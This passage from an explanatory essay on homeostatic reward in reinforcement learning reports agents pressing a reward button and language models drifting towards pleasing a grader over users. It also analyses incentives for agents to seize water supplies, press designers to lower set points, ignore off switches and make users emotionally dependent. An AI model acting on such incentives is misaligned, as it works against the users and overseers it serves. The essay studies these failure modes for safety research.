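Other predictions were too pessimistic. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, Metoyer expected only 3 of 20 runs to solve DoorKey, but all 20 did. In KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, Metoyer predicted 12 farmers in 20 runs, but there were none.

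So the best policy predicted agents' behavior well when pressing the button carried a penalty of 0.1, and very badly when there was no penalty. The experiments do not show when the best policy is a good predictor in general, because they cover only two small puzzles and one algorithm, with almost no variation in its settings. Metoyer did not vary the small bonus that PPO gives for keeping a policy random, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up nearly random.

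### Turner's argument about reward

The results look less strange if a trained agent is not trying to maximise its reward, as *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. This process doesn't require the agent to represent the reward or want it.

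Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about that above everything else. Training also favors agents that pursue something that always accompanies reward as much as agents that pursue reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in a world, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

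Another objection comes from theorems showing that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return, but these assume that the agent tries everything often enough. An agent that has never pressed a reward button has never been rewarded for pressing it, and Turner argues that a capable agent would have a reason to leave the button alone. If it cares about clean rooms, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead, and the rooms would stay dirty.

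The argument covers *model-free policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from experience instead of planning with a learned model of the world. The four-legged animals that kept eating blue food after training ended seem to fit this account, since they continued a habit that reward had once strengthened.

Metoyer's experiment is an example of a case that Turner treats separately, in which an agent hits the button by chance early in training and the reward makes it more likely to hit the button again. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee how pressing the button would change it. Agents in DoorKey had the button from the first step and pressed it by chance about once every seven steps. They were also far too simple to anticipate how a reward would change them. Their failure therefore does not refute the argument about capable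 agents, but it shows that leaving a button within reach during early training can be harmful even when pressing it gains the agent almost nothing.

One reply to Turner is that some agents are built to aim at reward. An agent that predicts the future reward of each option and picks the highest will press a button once it predicts that pressing it will yield more reward than the alternatives. It can predict this from an accurate model without ever having pressed the button. The same could apply to a model-free agent that generalises well enough to learn what its rewards have in common.

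Recent evidence from language models gives this reply some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader rewards. They then measured whose preferences the models followed when the grader's conflicted with those of users or developers. The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. In a model they had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the original model.

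These models differ from the agents in Turner's main argument because they were trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning began, and could already represent what a grader is. Turner says that the essay does not analyse this case. The essay also allows for agents that care about reward, but less than they care about other things. A rising tendency to side with the grader is compatible with that, but it counts against assuming that concern for reward will stay weak as training continues.

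## When the measured signal departs from the real need

An agent can collect unearned reward without tampering with anything if the signal that tracks its needs is wrong. In the corridor, the change reward was accurate because a drink filled the water store at once. Real food and drink take minutes or hours to affect the body, so an animal that waited for the full effect would have to work out which of its many earlier actions had caused it.

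### Taste as a forecast

To explain why rats show no eagerness for milk that goes straight into the stomach, Keramati and Gutkin treat taste as a forecast of what food will do. Write K̂ for the predicted change in the animal's internal state and K for the true one. The reward uses the forecast,

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂),

but the body moves to H + K. The estimate may come from evolution or from earlier learning, and if it is biased, seeking reward need not keep the animal near its set point. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, to an estimate that is too high.

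Suppose an agent is 10 units short of energy, its drive equals the shortfall, and its energy does not run down by itself. For a portion of sugar, the predicted energy gain K̂ and the actual gain K are both 5. The first two portions each give a reward of 5 and bring the agent to its set point, and a third would give −5. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total for the two portions is 9.5. A sweetener with the same taste has K̂ = 5 but K = 0. The first sip gives a reward of 5 because the shortfall is predicted to drop from 10 to 5. The shortfall actually stays at 10, so every later sip also gives 5, and the discounted total for sipping forever is 50.

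The return from an accurate change reward could never be that high, because it cannot exceed the distance to the set point, which is 10 here. That limit depends on each step starting from the value where the last one ended. When the forecast is wrong, the reward for one sip is based on a drop in the shortfall from 10 to a predicted 5, and the reward for the next sip starts from 10 again, so the total can exceed 10.

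The agent also has a reason to stay hungry. At the set point, a sip of sweetener is forecast to overshoot by 5, so its reward is −5. The agent must be at least 5 units short to receive the full reward. If the drive is the square of the shortfall, the reward for a sip rises from 25 at a shortfall of 5 to 75 at 10 and 175 at 20.

### Water by mouth and water by tube

Keramati and Gutkin support the forecast with an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. The green key then stopped working and a new yellow key delivered water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that drank pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down. The animals with the tube never adopted the yellow key, although it gave them the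 same amount of water.

In the simulation, the agent learns how much water to expect from each key, but only from water it tastes. When water is delivered by mouth, the expected amount for the yellow key rises and pecking increases, then falls as the agent's water level approaches the set point. When water is delivered through the tube, the expected amount and the reward both stay at zero, so the agent stops pecking both keys and remains thirsty.

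When McFarland varied how much of the water went by each route, the animals still stopped after the same total. The model reproduces this because the forecast determines how rewarding a peck is, while the water actually received determines when the thirst ends. A simulated agent that received half of each unit through the tube learned to expect half a unit, worked more slowly and stopped at the same point. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach that point sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

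The same division explains why a sweetener is such a bad case, since it has the part that makes an animal start consuming it but lacks the part that makes the animal stop.

### Eating past the set point

When Keramati and Gutkin submitted their theory to the journal *eLife*, an editor objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. The published paper answers the point about food by adding a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food, which the animal receives however full it is:

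r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

In the simulations, agents started 50 units below the set point. Those given ordinary food settled at the set point, while those given palatable food with the same energy content ate more and settled above it. Agents that could choose between the two preferred the palatable food.

If the drive is the squared shortfall, adding a bonus T to a food with K units of energy has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, or as reading the body's energy as T/2K lower than it is. With T = 20 and K = 5, the shift is 2 units. An agent that considers only its next reward would eat ordinary food whenever it was more than 2.5 units short, and each meal would leave it up to 2.5 units over. With the bonus, it would eat whenever it was more than 0.5 units short and end up as much as 4.5 over. The same bonus on a food with K = 1 would raise the set point by 10. The food's energy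 limits how much the agent eats, because each extra portion increases the penalty for overshooting. A treat with no energy would have no such limit.

This describes overeating well, but T is an addition to the theory, and the animal's needs do not determine how large T is. One of the journal's reviewers had complained that the first version's results seemed to come from tuning free parameters, and the complaint also applies to T.

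### A set point that a drug can move

Cocaine needs a different explanation, because the drug may change the variable itself that the brain regulates. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which a dose quickly raises an internal variable towards its set point, which makes the dose rewarding. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

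The model reproduces a well-known result in rats. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake steady, while those with six hours a day gradually increased theirs to a level 200 per cent greater. In the model, the set point recovers during 23 hours without the drug but not during 18. Maintaining a higher set point then takes more cocaine, partly because the body clears the drug faster at high concentrations.

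Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction. In their model, a rat tries to stay close to the set point, both above and below it, so it waits longer before taking a dose it expects to be large. Earlier models assumed that a rat takes another dose as soon as its level falls below the set point. If the dose suddenly shrinks, the new model predicts that the rat will wait as usual, find that one dose no longer restores its level, and take several in quick succession. The researchers gave 21 rats doses of 1 milligram for an hour and then doses of 0.125 milligrams. As predicted, the first two intervals between the small doses were significantly shorter than the intervals after the rats had settled down. This is good evidence that rats regulate their level around a target, but it does not test whether the target rises with use.

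*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) presents a rival model in which the fault lies in learning. The drug adds a burst of dopamine, the brain chemical thought to carry the prediction error. No expectation can cancel this burst, so the error never falls to zero and the agent comes to choose the drug too often. This model has no target level for the drug. However, rats take large doses less often than small ones, and their total intake hardly varies with dose size, which is easier to explain if they are regulating something.

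A weakness of the homeostatic account is that it requires rats to have a deficit before they have ever tried cocaine, because a dose is rewarding only if the animal is already below its set point. Most laboratory rats learn to take the drug, so the account implies that most start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave them short of stimulation, and cite an experiment in which rats in a large, enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats housed alone. But they acknowledge that the only objective measure of the deficit is the drug-taking it is supposed to explain.

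### Reward from digestion

All of this treats taste as the source of the reward for eating. Weber and Yee (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the signal that sustains this reward arises later, during digestion and below awareness, while earlier signals help the animal learn and plan. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, go further and describe gut signals as necessary and sufficient to sustain food reward, and delicious flavours as learned cues that are neither.

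The two accounts make different predictions if the forecast from taste never changes.

| Case | Reward from a fixed forecast | Reward from digestion |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet drink without calories | Rewarding whenever the animal is hungry | Loses its appeal unless nutrients follow |
| A flavour that water in the stomach always follows | No change in preference | Animals come to prefer the flavour |
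| Overeating | The food is too pleasant | The gut's signals are too weak |

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, tested the case in the middle row. When thirsty mice drank, 22 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to the licking. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the water bottle was gone, 39 per cent became active as water reached the blood. Water salty enough to dehydrate the body produced only the early response.

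Grove and colleagues then gave mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one sent water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent salt solution. After three training sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that came with water. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons from the tenth minute onwards, after the drink had gone, the mice did not learn the preference.

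That rules out a fixed forecast, but Keramati and Gutkin allow animals to learn theirs. The late signal could then correct K̂, while taste still supplies the reward for each sip. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* defends a similar view. Food delivered directly into the stomach does not reinforce actions unless the volume is large, partly because each small amount takes effect too slowly to reward a particular action. Grove and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to make animals work for fluid delivered only to the stomach had failed. Their result fits either view, since silencing the neurons would block learning whether the late signal is the reward or a correction to the forecast.

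Evidence from people is mixed. Sung and Small cite experiments in which nutrients in the gut led people to eat more of a flavour without changing how much they liked it. *Metabolic interoceptive rewards shape affect, but not action* reports nearly the reverse, that metabolic rewards influenced how people felt but not how they acted.

Sung and Small collect evidence against the idea that pleasure causes overeating. People eat more of ultra-processed foods than of other foods without rating them as more likeable, and drugs that reduce appetite by imitating the gut hormone GLP-1 do not seem to make food less pleasant. When researchers put fat directly into people's stomachs, activity in a reward-related brain region changed in people of healthy weight but not in people with obesity, even after those with obesity had lost a tenth of their weight. The ratings are weaker evidence against T itself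 than against pleasure, because T could affect behaviour without affecting conscious liking.

A weaker signal can lead a homeostatic agent to eat more, even though it makes each meal less rewarding. Suppose an agent is 10 units short and its sensor registers only half of every 5-unit portion. The agent receives 2.5 points per portion instead of 5, but it needs four portions instead of two before the sensor reads zero, so it eats twice as much.

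### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

The designer of an artificial agent has to choose between an early estimate that may be biased and a later measurement that may be accurate. The two signals also fail in different ways.

If a sensor reads an agent's energy 2 units too low, the agent will keep its energy 2 units too high. It cannot exploit the error to keep collecting reward, because the sensor gives the same reading each time the agent returns to the same condition, so the rewards around the cycle still add up to zero. An error that only scales the distance from the set point leaves the target unchanged. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* simulates altered body sensing by multiplying this distance by a constant. An agent that senses half its hunger still has zero drive at the set point, but it will make less effort to get there if effort is penalized.

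Random noise affects a change reward more than a level reward on any single step, because a change reward contains the errors of two readings. If those errors are independent, their combined variance is twice that of the error in a level reward. The errors mostly cancel over time, since a reading that is too high raises one reward and lowers the next, but they can still impair learning. In the four-legged animal that Yoshida and colleagues trained, a sensor error of 0.01 units would be more than sixty times a nutrient's decline in one step but only a tenth of what a food ball supplied, so the animal could still detect a meal.

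Forecast errors do not cancel in this way. A consistent error misleads the agent, as the sweetener shows, and when the drive is curved, even an unbiased forecast can mislead it. Suppose a food is worth 5 units, but its taste suggests 2 or 8 with equal probability. If the agent's shortfall is 10 and its drive is the square of the shortfall, an accurate forecast gives a reward of 75, while the noisy one gives 66 on average. The agent would therefore undervalue food whose taste is an unreliable sign of its worth.

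Accurate measurement has its own drawback, which is delay. Suppose the agent is 10 units short and each 5-unit portion takes three steps to reach its stores. An agent that eats one portion per step until its stores are full will eat five portions when it needed two, because three are still on the way when the measured shortfall reaches zero. It ends up 15 units over. Simulated rats in the cocaine model overshoot for the same reason at the start of a session, then pause while the excess wears off.

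A late measurement would still penalise the surplus when it arrived, giving change rewards of +5, +5, −5, −5 and −5 for the five portions. A forecast from taste would be worse, because it would give 5 points for every portion, a total of 25 for a shortfall of 10. Either agent needs to observe what it has already swallowed. According to *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*, animals have such a signal from stretch sensors in the gut, which indicate how much energy will soon arrive, while the hormone leptin indicates long-term stores.

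Delay also weakens a reward. Grove and colleagues' late signal arrives after ten minutes, which is 600 steps for an agent that acts once per second. A reward 600 steps away keeps about 0.2 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 55 per cent at γ = 0.999.

A designer can combine the two signals by rewarding the agent immediately according to the estimate, then using the measurement to correct the estimate. Deducting the excess reward later is not enough, because the penalty is discounted. If the sweetener gives 5 points at the first taste and the agent loses 5 points ten steps later, the sip is still worth about 3.3 points at γ = 0.9. It is better to correct the estimate itself. If each measurement closes a fifth of the gap between K̂ and K, successive sips give 5, 4, 3.2 and so on, which adds up to 25 points before the sweetener loses its value.

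To do this, the agent must connect a late measurement with the right food. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* describes how a brain might do this: signals of illness after a meal reactivate the neural pattern of the new flavour the animal recently tasted. An artificial agent could keep a record of what it ate and when, but the record won't help if its senses cannot tell two foods apart. If half of the sweet things it eats are sugar and half are sweetener, K̂ settles at 2.5, which is the correct average but not the right value for either food.

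## Bounded needs, safety and the well-being of others

An agent with accurate sensors has no reason to keep eating once its stores are full. Some AI safety researchers want to build the same kind of limit into the goals of more capable systems. An AI with the goal of making exactly 100 paperclips, for example, could stop at 100. These researchers often contrast such limited goals with that of the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible.

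### The case for goals that can be met

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of test worlds, early versions of which Joel Pyykkö co-wrote, and makes two arguments for homeostatic goals. The first is that a homeostatic goal penalises too much as well as too little, so pushing one variable ever higher works against the goal. An agent near its target also has little left to gain, which gives it less reason to take extreme action. The second is that meeting one need cannot make up for neglecting another, so an agent with several needs has to divide its efforts among them. For goals without a natural limit, such as collecting gold, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, which make a neglected goal worth more than one the agent has already pursued at length.

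The second argument depends on how the designer combines the goals. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, subtracts a weighted penalty for unmet needs from a task reward, and suggests that task success may then be unable to compensate for internal instability. But subtraction allows that compensation. If unmet needs subtract 5 points and the task adds 6, the agent gains a point by neglecting its needs. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the penalty grow without limit or rule out some conditions altogether.

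Homeostasis might also make agents easier to control. A few fairly simple brain circuits adjust how much a person wants food, and people rarely try to stop them, although the rest of the brain is vastly more complex. Optimists take this as evidence that a designer could steer a capable agent by adjusting its needs. Changing a need can also change behavior immediately. In one experiment, animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt.

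An artificial agent could do something similar by learning a separate return for each need, as Strannegård's animats do. If the reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the expected return of a fixed policy is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are its expected returns for the two needs. When the designer changes the weights, the agent can therefore revalue its options without further experience. However, V₁ and V₂ describe the policy the agent was following when it learned them, and the best policy for the new weights may be different. The method also works only for a drive that adds the needs together, not for one that takes a root of the total.

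With a change reward, an agent can earn points when the designer changes its settings. This follows from the formula, but no experiment described here has tested it. The corridor agent starts with 4 units of water and a set point of 10. If the designer lowers the set point to 5, the shortfall drops from 6 to 1, and the agent earns 5 points without drinking. An agent that could influence the designer would have a reason to ask for a lower set point. The designer could instead use the current settings to calculate both drives in each subtraction, but then rewards no longer cancel when the agent returns to its starting state. If water counts double while the agent drinks and single while it gets thirsty, the agent earns 12 − 6 = 6 points each time it gains and loses 6 units.

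### Agents that did not learn when to stop

Pihlakas tested agents in grid worlds with a walled-in area of 5 × 5 cells. In the homeostatic worlds, an agent scored negatively whenever its level of food or drink was outside an acceptable range. The learning algorithms included PPO and DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Each trained for about a million steps and was then tested on new layouts, in 100 trials. The language model GPT-4o-mini had only one trial, with a single 400-step episode to learn from before the test. The table gives average scores, with ranges where Pihlakas tried several network designs.

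| World | Random actions | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food, with a range | −90.8 | −91.6 to −90.7 | −92.4 to −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink, with ranges | −181.8 | −184.4 to −182.1 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini could find and eat food almost perfectly when more was always better. When it was possible to eat too much, they did about as badly as an agent acting at random. The task was easy for a program that followed hand-written rules. Training and testing on the same layout helped DQN a little, but its best average with one need was still −72.9.

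GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs was exactly twice its score with one, and some trained agents got the same two scores on the fixed layout. They may all have reached the worst possible result, perhaps by eating constantly or not at all, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

These agents received a penalty for being outside the range, so their reward was closer to a level reward than a change reward. Yoshida's simulated four-legged animals did learn to balance two nutrients with a change reward, but they trained for up to 150 million steps. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that homeostasis is unlearnable, or which reward works best for learning it. It does undermine the idea that rewarding moderation is enough to make an agent behave moderately.

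In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text-only task that did not require finding food. The models were asked to keep one or two internal values near a target of 100 over 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, random fluctuations moved the values by a few units, and the model then read its new levels and rewards. It could correct a value that was too high just by waiting.

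Both models mostly succeeded with one value, but with two they sometimes pushed one far above its target after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o-mini had both values within 5 units of the target at step 8, but by step 31 the second was 309 units too high. From then on the model usually raised the amount it consumed by 5 units each time, and at step 99 it chose 325, which left the value 10,984 units too high. The first value stayed within 10 units of the target in the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this run.

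*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), an account of the same work, reports that models usually did not recover after such a turn. A language model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, so that a few increases in a row lead to more, or it may fall back on the assumption that more reward is always available. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not test these explanations, and they chose to illustrate types of failure instead of reporting how common each one was.

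Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Neither was trained on a homeostatic reward, and the needs were only described in their input text. The result is a reason for caution about giving a general-purpose model bounded goals through instructions, but it is weak evidence about agents whose training reward comes from their own needs.

### Guarding a full store

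Even a perfectly trained homeostatic agent can have reasons to acquire resources. More water is no use to it now, but it may still gain from securing water for later.

Suppose an agent is at its set point, with W = 0, and on every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its supplies fail permanently and its well-being drops to −20. At γ = 0.99, this risk lowers the discounted average of its future well-being by about 1.8 points. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1.8 points to eliminate the risk, whether by storing water, fencing off the pool or driving away competitors. At γ = 0.9, the figure is about 0.2. A smaller risk gives a smaller incentive, but the incentive never reaches zero, and when all the agent's needs are met, no other need competes for its time.

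The limit on reward therefore limits how much the agent will sacrifice for security, which is an advantage, but it does not limit how much the agent harms others in the process. If the agent loses almost nothing by taking over the whole water supply, a gain of 0.2 is enough to make the takeover worthwhile.

Extra needs make an agent safer only if they cover what it might damage. An agent that needs food and water balances those two needs without considering the people who drink from the same pool. The same gap appears if an agent with modest goals can build a second agent to keep those goals met. The first agent can continue as usual while the second works without rest. One reply is that a well-designed agent would also care about the second agent's side effects, but then its safety comes from that concern and not from the limit on its needs.

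Shutdown is more complicated because the agent's incentive depends on the well-being value the designer assigns to being shut down. If shutdown, like death, leaves W unchanged, the corridor agent loses about 2 points if switched off just before a meal and gains about 2 if switched off just after one, while an agent that could stay at its set point is indifferent. Many safety researchers would welcome that indifference, but such an agent is also indifferent to dying. Setting death at −20 removes the indifference to dying, but if shutdown has the same value, the corridor agent loses about 15 points whenever someone switches it off.

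A designer could distinguish death from shutdown by giving death a low value and treating shutdown as an interruption, like a time limit. Shutdown would then not lower the return the agent learns from, provided that the algorithm accurately estimated the rewards the agent would have received had it kept running. But the agent would still have no reason to keep the off switch working.

All of this concerns the best policy, which an agent may not learn. Metoyer's agents mostly failed their puzzle once they could reset their needs, which shows that a bounded reward does not guarantee that an agent learns its task either.

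### A monkey with food and a monkey without

The obvious way to make an agent take account of others is to include their needs in its drive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested this in simulations based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) repeated the experiments and added one in which agents had to work out each other's needs.

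In the simplest version, a "possessor" has food and a "partner" does not. Each has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. On every step, the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the partner's energy high. The episode ends if either one's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor's reward is a change reward.

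Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs each.

| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | Does not learn to help |
| Affective empathy | no | yes, at half weight | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Full empathy | yes | yes, at half weight | Shares mainly when the partner is hungry |

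"Empathy" here refers only to what enters the agent's observations and its reward. Under affective and full empathy, the drive is

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The drive function explains the pattern. Low energy has a drive of −ln 0.05 and high energy a drive of −ln 0.95, so an agent that recovers gains a reward of about 2.94. The partner's drive has half weight, so feeding a hungry partner gives the possessor 1.47. A well-fed possessor that passes the food instead of eating it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of 0.29, so passing is clearly better. If both are hungry, eating gives the possessor 2.94 and passing gives it 1.47, so it should eat first.

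Without the coupling, the possessor gains nothing by passing food, so it has no reason to share even when it sees that its partner is hungry. In that sense the result follows from the reward function. The experiment also shows that PPO can learn the sharing policy when the reward favours it.

However, Yoshida and Man did not test a condition in which the possessor is penalized when the episode ends because its partner starves. Without that penalty, a well-fed possessor under a change reward loses almost no reward when the episode ends, because its energy is already high and it would have earned about zero by living on. A penalty would have given it a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, and seeing the partner's energy could then have helped. The results show that an agent's own needs did not lead to sharing in these worlds, but they leave open whether those needs could do so under other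 conditions.

### Carrying food and reading faces

The pattern held when helping took more work. In a corridor of five cells, the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. Energy was now a continuous value with a set point of 0, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with each portion of food. The drive was the square of the energy value, and the episode ended if either agent's energy got a full unit away from the set point.

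If both agents are half a unit short, a portion gives the possessor a reward of 9 points if it eats and 4.5 if it passes the food on. Ignoring walking time, the possessor should therefore eat until it is about 0.28 units short before it feeds the partner. With a weight of one half, the agent helps its partner but leaves it roughly twice as hungry as itself.

In a third world, both agents could move around a field, and accidents occasionally left one of them unable to move until the other brought food. An immobile agent whose energy was at −0.7 had about 300 steps before it fell below −1 and the episode ended. Without coupling, the agents did not help each other, even though either might later need rescuing. With coupling, Yoshida and Man observed one agent collect food and bring it to its stranded partner. The pattern was the same in the earlier and later versions of this world, although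 a portion of food was worth 0.3 units in the first and 0.1 in the second.

In the earlier experiments, the simulator supplied the partner's exact energy. In the last experiment, each agent had an "expression", five numbers that a fixed random network produced from its energy, as a face might reveal hunger. Both agents used the same network. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions, since it knew its own energy, and then applied the decoder to its partner's expressions. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

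| What the possessor received | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded energy as an observation only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Decoded energy in its drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so agents that only observed its energy barely helped it. Surprisingly, agents whose decoder had random settings still helped somewhat, as the right-hand column shows. Yoshida and Man suggest that continuous energy values may be the reason. Perhaps a random decoder's output still tends to change in a consistent direction as the partner gets hungrier, which would make it a crude but usable signal.

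*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) found the same contrast in a recurrent controller simple enough to inspect and disable part by part. An agent with access to its partner's state helped only if that state fed into the agent's own regulation.

The trained decoder relies on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. If the partner expressed hunger differently, the possessor would respond to a need the partner did not have. An agent that could alter the partner's expression directly would not need to fetch food.

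### Rewarding improvements in a person's life

In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI agents learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback would help determine how the agent combines them. This is a form of coupling in which the partner is a person and a fitness tracker takes the place of the expression.

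Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would stop a far more capable agent of this kind from turning against its users. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever someone presses a red button. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed and to seize control of the button if it can. It won't necessarily bypass the button by short-circuiting the wire behind the wall, because it values the button itself until it has tried that. Byrnes still thinks a solution probably exists, partly because some people, including very capable ones, have good values.

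By the same reasoning, an agent rewarded for a person's heart rate and sleep might seek control over that person's days, even if it never tampered with the tracker. A limit on the reward would not prevent this. If the person scores 7 out of 10, the agent can gain at most 3 more points, but it may find that strict supervision is the surest way to get them.

The table applies the change-reward formula to a person's measured well-being score to examine whether an agent rewarded this way would make the person miserable first so that it could cheer them up. The results are inferences, since none of the work described here reports training an agent this way.

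| What happens to the person's score | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from 7 to 4, returns to 7 ten steps later | −1.95 | −0.29 |
| Falls from 7 to 4 before measurement starts, then returns to 7 at once | +3 | +3 |
| Falls from 5 to 2 after surgery, rises to 7 ten steps later | −1.26 | +1.52 |

Lowering the score first does not benefit the agent if the whole decline counts against its return. If the decline is not measured, the agent gains a point of return for every point it takes off the starting value.

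That could easily happen by accident. For example, a company might reward an assistant for the improvement in a user's mood during each conversation. The assistant would earn nothing from a user whose mood is always at 7, but 2 points per conversation from a user whose mood drops to 5 between conversations and returns to 7 during each one. It would therefore gain if the user came to depend on it and felt worse without it. To remove this incentive, the company would also have to count the changes in mood between conversations.

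The surgery shows a different problem, which is that the agent's advice depends on the discount factor. The benefits last, but the agent would advise against surgery at γ = 0.9 and recommend it at γ = 0.99. Rewarding the level of well-being instead of the change would favour the same choices if measurement continued indefinitely, so the discounting is at fault. If a step is a day, even γ = 0.99 gives a benefit that begins a year from now less than 3 per cent of its full weight.

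A change reward would also influence whom an agent chose to help. The agent would earn the most by helping people with low scores and easily solved problems. Helping someone with a degenerative illness would bring only penalties, even if good care slowed the decline, unless the designer compared the person's score with what it would have been without the agent. The reward also treats the last measured score as permanent, so an agent would gain if its users took off their trackers when their scores were highest.
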